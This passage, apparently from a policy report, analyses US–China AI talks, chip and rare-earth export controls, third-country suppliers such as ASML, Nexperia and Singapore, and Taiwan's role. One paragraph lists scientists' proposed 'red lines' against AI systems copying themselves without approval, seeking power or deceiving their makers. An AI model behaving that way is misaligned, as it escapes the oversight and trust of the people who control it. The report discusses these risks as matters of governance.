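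| Pax Silica summit, Washington, 25–26 June | American initiative on technology supply chains; China not a member | Ten new partners, for a total of 24 signatories |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | Open to all 193 UN members; United States sent a White House adviser | Exchange of views; second session due in New York in May 2027 |
| AI for Good summit, Geneva, 7–10 July | American executives on a new commission; a Chinese state institute launched a testing initiative | Commission's first meeting, on access for people who are still offline |
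| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 July | Chinese government the host; no Western signatories | 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization |

The UN dialogue was the most inclusive of these meetings, but its participants had different priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. To avoid politicising its evidence, the UN's scientific panel made no policy recommendations in its report, which gave the two rivals shared facts but no text to negotiate over.

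Beijing and Washington also see the UN very differently. A Chinese spokesman welcomed the bilateral dialogue in September and in the same answer called for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so it does not see the UN as neutral ground. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the two powers first cooperated on particular problems, such as incidents involving open models.

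### What unofficial meetings pass on

The two countries' AI experts had met unofficially well before their governments first held talks on the subject. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and American, Chinese and British officials knew about them. Of the known contacts before the November 2023 summit, these came closest to the work of a go-between, although the officials' knowledge of the meetings does not show that they acted on them.

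The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. Participants first met in England in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving its makers. China's cybersecurity standards committee later named some of the same dangers in its framework. The scientists may have influenced the committee, but these risks were widely discussed by then, and its members could have learned of them elsewhere.

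According to Edelman, ideas from the Brookings–Tsinghua series are supposed to reach governments because serving officials rely on outside experts to work out possible directions. He told Brookings that officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each problem. He compared this process with a UN expert group on cybersecurity on which he worked. He did not claim that unofficial participants have better access than diplomats, and he named no idea from the series that either government had adopted.

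The incident channel is the best candidate. Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the series, proposed one four months before the governments agreed to build it. But American officials brought the proposal to New York, and an emergency line is an obvious idea for anyone who knows Cold War history.

A Cold War case offers better evidence of a meeting's influence, because a leader repeated a specific, dated proposal within months. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons, proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests. In December, Khrushchev told Kennedy he would accept three such stations on Soviet territory. Even so, the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

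Evidence of this kind may be rare for AI, because the deniability that Edelman values also gives officials a reason to hide where an idea came from. That makes the benefits of unofficial talks hard to prove or disprove, and scepticism is reasonable. Ryan Hass said he had met such scepticism both in government and since leaving. *Talking to the Enemy*, political scientist Dalia Dassa Kaye's 2007 study of unofficial dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, found that they often changed how participants thought but much less often changed policy.

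Fey and Ramsay's argument adds another reason for doubt, because experts close to the Chinese or American government have the same motive as officials to misstate what their government would accept. The problem is smaller for technical ideas, such as a form for reporting AI incidents, because people can judge whether the idea would work regardless of who proposes it. Unofficial talks are therefore likely to be better at supplying an agenda than at revealing whether a government is ready to talk.

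### Do large forums create two blocs?

Some analysts worry that large forums worsen the rivalry by giving each power a group to lead. Several experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary feared that Pax Silica and China's new organisation would together have this effect. Komaitis warns that if every AI question becomes a national security question, governance may shrink to bargaining between blocs. He also objects to treating developing countries as territory to win, when many mainly want computing power, skills and AI that works in their own languages.

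A power that leads a group of countries may find it harder to compromise with its rival, because partners who joined for protection or access could see a deal as a betrayal. Countries that join only one group also become somewhat less useful as go-betweens. These problems apply less to the Bletchley summit and the UN dialogue, because both brought American and Chinese officials together.

So far the blocs look weak. Participants in the same discussion said the Chinese organisation was largely for show and had few African members, and several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. The two governments still met in September, soon after both groups had expanded. If Washington sought talks because it feared losing its lead, as some Chinese commentators said, Beijing's success in recruiting partners may even have made the Americans more interested in talking. A better sign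 that the blocs were growing stronger would be a government turning down a bilateral meeting on AI, or a shared definition of an incident, because its partners objected.

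## Chip and mineral dependence between the United States and China

The United States and China can do each other serious economic harm, while most third countries have little to withhold from either. American companies design the leading AI chips, and Chinese companies refine most of the rare earths and several other minerals used in chips, motors and weapons. Washington has restricted chip exports since 2022, and Beijing began restricting gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Analysts disagree about whether such pressure brings a rival to AI talks or convinces it that the talks are another way to hold it back.

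### What each side can withhold

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading American supplier, designs the chips and provides the software that developers use to program them. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but American export rules apply to many foreign products made with American technology. Washington can also restrict chip design software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together held more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for this software in 2025, according to Xinhua.

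Chinese chipmakers are replacing American ones in China. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 41 percent of AI chip shipments in 2025. The two estimates probably count different things, such as whole servers and individual chips. Neither shows that China has enough chips, since domestic companies can easily gain share when chips are scarce.

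China's strongest hold is on rare earth refining. Many countries have deposits of these 17 metals, but few have the plants to separate them or turn them into the magnets used in motors and missiles. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share at 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of magnet production. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but the International Energy Agency published the same figures for 2024. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up within ten months, which seems very optimistic.

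| Product | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Primary low-purity gallium | China: 99% of world production, 2025 | US Geological Survey, in The Straits Times |
| Natural graphite | China: about 80% of world production, 2025 | US Geological Survey, in The Straits Times |
| Mined antimony | China: 36% of world production, 2025 | US Geological Survey, in The Straits Times |
| Refined rare earths | China: 91% of the world total | Freedom Bunker |
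| Rare-earth magnets | China: 94% of world production | Freedom Bunker |
| AI servers in China | Foreign suppliers: 21% of the market, 2026 forecast | TrendForce, in The Korea Times |
| Chip design software in China | Three suppliers: more than 70% of the market, 2025 | Xinhua |

### How a chokepoint becomes power, and how it wears out

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how such positions turn into coercive power. Companies build global networks for efficiency, so money, data and parts often pass through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what goes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). In 2012, for example, SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected many Iranian banks under European and American pressure,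 and Iran had no good substitute.

In this account, a government needs not only a large market share but also laws that let it control the hub and officials who can apply them. The United States already had a licensing office and rules covering foreign-made goods when it restricted AI chips. China has since built similar institutions. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value.

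A country that uses a chokepoint gives the countries it targets a reason to find other supplies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 points if it were cut off from foreign chips and would have to spend 20 to build its own chip industry. If its leaders see a 10 percent chance of being cut off, their expected loss is 10 points, less than the 20 needed to build, so they keep buying. If the supplier then blocks some sales and they raise their estimate to 40 percent, their expected loss rises to 40 and building becomes worthwhile. Resuming sales may not change their minds, because by then they have paid for the factories and seen what the supplier is willing to do.

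Both countries are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Technological self-reliance is a central aim of China's current five-year plan. In November 2026, Trump and the leaders of India, Australia and Japan promoted deals to depend less on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

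### Chip controls as a grievance

Xi regularly raised export controls in his talks with Biden, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings. In Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials protested the controls and tied progress on AI safety to their removal, according to former Biden officials cited by The Korea Times. The published Chinese account confirms the protest but does not mention this condition.

Washington kept the controls, and the two sides never held a second round in Geneva. In December 2024 the Biden administration widened them, and Beijing retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The chip dispute does not seem to have ended the AI talks, since Xi agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024 with the controls still in force. The Fudan University researchers criticize the controls but do not blame them for the lapse. They write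 that the second round never reached the agenda after the new Trump administration took office.

By September 2026 the grievance had almost disappeared from the talks. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said nobody had brought up export controls in the AI discussion in New York. He also said the American side had taken all national security controls "off the table" in the trade talks, so Chinese officials may have seen little point in raising them. Chan found their silence strange and thought China's progress in making its own chips had made the existing controls easier to tolerate. Paul Triolo suggested that neither government could admit to discussing the subject, because powerful groups in both countries would treat any movement as a concession. If he is right, the two sides said more about chips in private than the public accounts show.

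China renewed the complaint on 17 November, the day after Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Its Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures. But Beijing didn't publicly suspend the AI dialogue, and two days later it promised more cooperation on AI. There is no known record of the exchange planned for November. The chip dispute may have delayed it, but no official has said so.

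### Trading chips for minerals

The two governments have responded to each other's export controls with their own. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The same month, the United States began requiring them for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. Nvidia reported a charge of $5.5 billion as a result, according to *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In May, the United States also restricted sales of chip design software to China.

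Shortages of Chinese magnets soon disrupted Western car factories. Negotiators met in London in June, and China agreed to speed up its licences. The United States lifted the software restrictions in early July and cleared the H20 for sale again later that month, as Becher (2025) reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the magnet deal.

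Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Lutnick had said that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, the kind of dependence that Farrell and Newman would expect a government to avoid. Senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting, according to the Financial Times. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible security flaws in the chip.

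A second exchange of restrictions began in September 2025, when Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October Beijing broadened its rare-earth controls. After Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year. China also suspended its 2024 minerals ban, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025). Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times that China's mineral controls had helped force Washington to back down in that year's trade war.

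During the pause, Beijing still requires licences to export these minerals and bans their sale to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser told VOA. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, called the latest two-month extension of the pause a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

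No known deal exchanged chips or minerals for talks on AI safety. Dependence on minerals may have helped the talks indirectly by giving Washington a strong reason to keep returning to the trade negotiations where the two sides now discuss AI. Greer raised rare earths with He Lifeng again on 6 November 2026, according to VOA.

### The H200 and what Beijing's refusal reveals

In December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026), though Nvidia has newer chips that China still cannot buy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption that it would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

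- Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for use at home.
- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to have procedures for following export rules.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The US government charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the country for testing.

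The testing worried Beijing because Americans would handle the chips before they reached Chinese data centres. The Fudan University article mentions fears of tampering and backdoors. It adds that accepting the payment and the tests could amount to recognising Washington's right to set the rules of the supply chain.

The United States approved far more chips than China let in. From December 2025 to May 2026, it licensed the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy Nvidia's H200, but none had received any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. ByteDance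 and Tencent received small deliveries in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report in CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

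Three days later Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to develop its own chips. This is only half right, because Chinese companies were eager to buy the chips but their government was holding back purchases. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial Chinese market, roughly triple the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, CNA reported.

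The United States therefore has more leverage over Chinese companies than over Beijing. Beijing is keeping H200s in a warehouse during a shortage, so it is unlikely to concede much for permission to buy more, or to be very frightened by a threat to stop sales. It seems to want a few American chips for the hardest work, training new models, and to reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. In July, officials told companies to prefer Chinese chips for running models they had already trained, according to a report by the technology publication The Information, cited by CNA.

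Washington has more leverage from chipmaking equipment and the most advanced chips, which China cannot yet replace. Beijing responded angrily to the limits on renting chips abroad, which suggests that it valued this access. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Beijing may also have refused the H200 partly because it hoped for a better offer. According to CNA, Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

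The restrictions also hurt American chipmakers. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, argued in Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) that American chipmakers risked losing the Chinese market permanently, and that many American companies therefore opposed further confrontation. But Nvidia's revenue has grown rapidly with very little of it coming from China, so this pressure on Washington is weaker than it looks.

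### How controls change the balance

Chip controls also affect talks by helping to preserve the lead that, according to Bessent, lets the United States discuss AI with China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the American lead was "not irreversible" and that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to sustaining it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

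The same controls pushed China to develop its own chips, and Chan thinks the confidence this gave China made the controls less of an obstacle in September 2026. A policy meant to keep China behind may therefore have made Beijing more comfortable with talks, because its chip industry no longer depended on American permission. This change would have taken years, so it would explain the difference between 2024 and 2026 better than the choice of a particular month.

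Both governments can feel confident because Washington looks at chips and Beijing looks at models. The Fudan University researchers cite Stanford figures that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If the gap stays small in models and large in chips, Washington can go on believing that its lead is safe and Beijing that it is catching up. Those beliefs give them reasonable grounds to talk but make limits harder to agree on, because each side will expect a better bargain later.

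### Does easing the controls buy AI talks?

If easing chip controls bought AI talks, the talks should have opened after Washington relaxed its policy and lapsed after it tightened it.

| AI talks | American chip policy shortly before or during the period |
|---|---|
| November 2023: presidents agree to hold talks | Tightened in October 2023, which blocked chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
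| May 2024: Geneva meeting | Tightened a week earlier, when Washington revoked some licences to supply the Chinese company Huawei |
| June to December 2024: no second round | No major easing; tightened in December, almost seven months after Geneva |
| 2025: no official AI talks on record | Mixed: H20 restricted in April and cleared in July; H200 cleared in December |
| May 2026: presidents agree to resume talks | Partly eased in January, but no H200s delivered |
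| September 2026: New York meeting and new dialogue | Major controls still in force; a few H200s delivered from August |
| November 2026: promise of more cooperation; no known record of the planned exchange | Tightened on 16 November |

The United States and China have opened AI talks without a general easing of US chip controls. Both steps in the first series of talks came soon after the United States tightened its controls. The H20 decision of July 2025 was a real concession, but the presidents did not agree to AI talks until ten months later. When the dialogue began in September 2026, most of the 2022 restrictions were still in force.

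The H200 decision is the best evidence for the claim, because it came five months before the agreement to resume talks. But if Beijing had wanted the chip enough to agree to AI talks in exchange, it would presumably have let its companies buy it. Trump first said that chip controls had not come up at the May summit, then said that they had. Greer said that they were not a major topic.

Easing controls may still have helped talks indirectly. The exchanges of 2025 over chips and minerals helped to produce the trade truce, which made the summits and trade rounds of 2026 easier to hold. The table counts just as much against the opposite claim, that controls prevent talks, because the two governments twice opened talks shortly after a new restriction.

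### Pressure or containment

The argument for pressure, which McGuire makes about AI limits, is that a rival will bargain seriously only when it has something to fear or gain. China's own behaviour offers the best support for this, since its rare-earth controls brought Washington into negotiations in 2025. But those controls caused shortages within weeks, and Washington could end the shortages by lifting a few specific restrictions. An American chip ban does its damage more slowly. Pressure may also achieve little beyond attendance, because a government can join AI talks without changing anything it does.

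Two American executives disagree about which chip policy preserves the most power over China, though neither addresses how to start a dialogue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that a complete ban would push China to build its own industry, and he has long argued that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered that argument in January, saying that China was determined to build its own chips anyway and that sales gave it a "big boost" in the meantime. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Beijing's handling of the H200 supports Amodei's view that China will not let itself become dependent. Huang's claim that restrictions speed up Chinese substitution is stronger than his claim about dependence.

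Many Chinese scholars see the controls as evidence of what Washington really wants. The Fudan University researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. They think China is willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept conditional sales in place of fair market access. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing, warned in Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) that the controls could raise costs and break up supply chains. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that the friendly Shenzhen summit would not change America's decision to compete. Chinese scholars rarely depart far from official policy in public, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the leadership privately believes.

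Beijing joined the talks in 2026 despite suspecting that the United States wants to contain China, but that suspicion could do more damage if the talks turn to limits on AI. If the Americans asked to inspect Chinese data centres, for example, they would be asking for the same chip counts that American officials want in order to enforce their export controls. Beijing would have good reason to suspect the request even if those making it cared only about safety.

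The US Congress may cause the next dispute. The Senate's annual defence bill now includes the MATCH Act, which would press American allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Triolo expects Beijing to treat any new control as a breach of the Busan truce and to retaliate strongly by restricting rare earth supplies.

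## Third countries in the chip supply chain

The MATCH Act puts pressure on American allies because no country, including the United States, makes AI chips alone. The companies that make Nvidia's chips, and those that supply the necessary tools and memory, are mostly in East Asia and the Netherlands, and most of them also sell to China. On Kinne's theory, ties to both rivals should give suppliers a reason to keep them on good terms and a believable threat to use. But these ties also give each rival a reason to tell suppliers whom they may sell to.

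### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make Nvidia's chips. TSMC also depends on Japanese companies for chemicals and equipment, including Tokyo Electron's machines for coating silicon with light-sensitive film. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Malaysian plants package and test about 13 percent of the world's chips, though TSMC packages most of Nvidia's AI chips itself.

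Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The rest go directly to other countries, and some end up in data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf states. The Gulf states are buyers more than suppliers. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia.

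The table shows how much each state sold to the two rivals in 2024, using ASML's accounts for the Netherlands and customs data for the others. The Emirati figures also include imports.

| State | Main role | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | 41% of ASML's machine sales | About 17% of ASML's machine sales |
| Japan | Equipment and chemicals | 18% of exports | 20% of exports |
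| Taiwan | Making the chips | 32% of exports, with Hong Kong | 23% of exports |
| South Korea | Memory | 19% of exports | 19% of exports |
| Malaysia | Packaging, testing, data centres | 12% of exports | 13% of exports |
| Singapore | Trading hub, data centres | Roughly a tenth of exports | Roughly a tenth of exports |
| United Arab Emirates | Buyer | $102 billion in trade | $34 billion in trade |

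Most of these economies would suffer badly from losing either the US or the Chinese market. The balance between the two can also shift quickly. In 2025, American demand for AI servers raised the US share of Taiwan's exports to 31 percent, while the Chinese share fell to 27 percent.

To have real influence, a go-between would need to be free to withhold something from each side. Chip suppliers have little such freedom because American export rules cover much of what they make. ASML's EUV machines, for example, use a light source built in San Diego.

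### Dutch limits on lithography

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, the Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed to restrict exports of some older machines too. The Chinese ambassador in The Hague warned that his country would not simply accept this, but a Dutch licence requirement for the older machines took effect that September.

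Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy what they still could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. The Dutch government was therefore tightening its limits just as its most important technology company was earning more from China than ever. But ASML had a long queue of other customers to replace Chinese buyers. Because the Dutch government gave up little by restricting sales to China, Beijing could learn more from the limits about American pressure than about Dutch resolve.

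When the United States extended its export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Dutch officials had used their country's position in the supply chain to keep control of their own licensing, but there is no public sign that they used it to bring the rival states together.

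### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers buy by the billion. Its plant in southern China packages most of the chips it makes in Europe. The United States put Wingtech on its trade blacklist in December 2024 and extended the blacklist to subsidiaries, including Nexperia, on 29 September 2025.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself a veto over Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive. On 4 October Beijing banned exports from the company's Chinese plant. Within weeks Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers were warning of shortages.

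Karremans denied acting for Washington. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the blacklist. His concern about the company may have been sincere, but the American warning gave him a reason to act quickly.

The dispute eased after Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. The White House announced that Chinese exports from the plant would resume, and the truce suspended the blacklist extension, among other measures. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The United States and China had settled much of a Dutch dispute in their own bargain, without Dutch mediation, and the Dutch government then had to adjust to it. The quarrel inside the company continued because its Dutch and Chinese halves no longer trusted each other to deliver or to pay.

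### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that is meant to restrain Chinese companies but leaves most of the compliance work to companies in third countries. Since 2023 the United States had required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, but the requirement did not clearly cover rentals. Data centres near China therefore bought the chips and rented them out. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026). The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

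The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to any data centre in the world that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, so the rule would cover even a small training cluster.

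The text makes two main exemptions:

- Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a licence, if the exporter reports the shipments.
- Data centres can go on serving Chinese companies that use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

The first exemption lets Microsoft or Google build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. It also makes the licence requirement depend on who owns the chips as well as where they are, so one server in Johor may need a licence while another does not.

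Countries beyond these five are also affected. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies. The rule restores earlier licence requirements for three older groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster.

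Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An exporter must also find out who a data centre's customers are and who controls them. If the data centre's operator will not disclose this, officials will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. The Bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, though Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past business contestable. Holland & Knight reports that the Bureau has invited companies that broke the 2023 rule to come forward.

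The text also warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that officials reviewing an application for one of the five countries will consider how well its government enforces export controls and works with the Bureau.

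Singapore and Malaysia chose to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials carry out checks there. Singapore's digital minister met the responsible American official on 17 November to discuss keeping access to advanced technology for "trusted" users. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply, although the industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021. Brazil had made no statement when The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) appeared. A week after the rule, the United States put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on its trade blacklist, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

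Within days, bankers were reassessing plans to finance chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based company that was to supply computing power to ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Chinese developers were already looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local companies with no obvious ties to China.

Beijing blamed Washington and left the five countries alone. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "typical economic coercion" and of interfering in China's cooperation with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry asked for a return to consultation and threatened countermeasures only if the United States kept "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US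 restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Punishing Singapore or Malaysia would have driven away countries whose data centres Chinese companies still hoped to use.

Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out. Bessent and Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump. Xi said that disagreements the two sides could not resolve immediately "should be managed constructively", which The Straits Times interpreted as a veiled reference to the American measures. According to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), he called for open trade and technology development in a speech to the other APEC leaders the same day.

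Beijing may have shown restraint partly because of how it interpreted the rule's origins. Rush Doshi, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. The Straits Times reported that Chinese officials saw divisions within the administration behind the new curbs, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump. A restriction is easier to tolerate when it seems to come from a domestic quarrel than when it seems to be the president's settled policy. The rule did not stop the summit, though a summit planned months ahead is harder to cancel than a meeting of AI officials with no announced date.

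### Taiwan's double role

Taiwan's trade figures resemble those of the other suppliers, but it could not act as a go-between because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and objects to other governments' official contacts with it. Taiwan affects the talks in two opposite ways.

Taiwan's chip industry makes a war over the island more expensive for both China and the United States. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and a war would almost certainly stop production. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output, and that in the first year China would lose almost 17 percent of its GDP and the United States almost 7 percent. Taiwanese commentators call the protection the industry gives Taiwan the "silicon shield".

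Taiwan's chip industry may be giving the island less protection from war than it used to. In late 2024 TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, on American orders, so China would now lose less if production of those chips, the ones Washington cares about most, were interrupted. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona as part of a planned $165 billion investment, which would gradually reduce American losses from an interruption. Beijing still has a great deal to lose in ordinary chips and other trade across the strait, and both sides have always had other reasons to avoid a war.

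Taiwan's status is also the dispute most likely to halt talks. After Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, Beijing suspended both military contacts and climate talks with Washington, although the climate talks had nothing to do with Taiwan. It resumed the climate talks after Biden and Xi met that November. In 2024 Beijing suspended the nuclear consultations, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

When force would be ruinous, a government needs other ways to show anger, and cancelling a meeting is one of the least damaging. The expected damage that makes war over Taiwan unlikely may therefore make interruptions to dialogue more likely. A channel for AI incidents would be as vulnerable to these interruptions as the military hotline was in 2022.

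However, Beijing does not always cancel everything. In December 2025 Washington approved about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, one of its largest packages ever. China sanctioned 20 American defence companies and held military exercises around the island, but the trade truce survived and the presidents agreed to AI talks five months later. No AI dialogue existed to suspend that December, but the episode supports the case for keeping AI talks attached to trade talks.

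### Pax Silica: lost ties or a joint voice

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring friendly countries into a shared AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar followed in January 2026. A central aim is to depend less on suppliers that could use their position to coerce others, which in practice mostly means China.

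If the project succeeds, its members will lose some of the dual ties that could give them influence. Under Kinne's formula, a supplier that halved its trade with China would contribute about 29 percent less to the restraint on the two rivals, and one that ended that trade would contribute nothing. Beijing would also have less reason to trust a message from a government that had joined its rival's group. The United Arab Emirates had begun to loosen its ties with China earlier. G42, the country's leading AI company, removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

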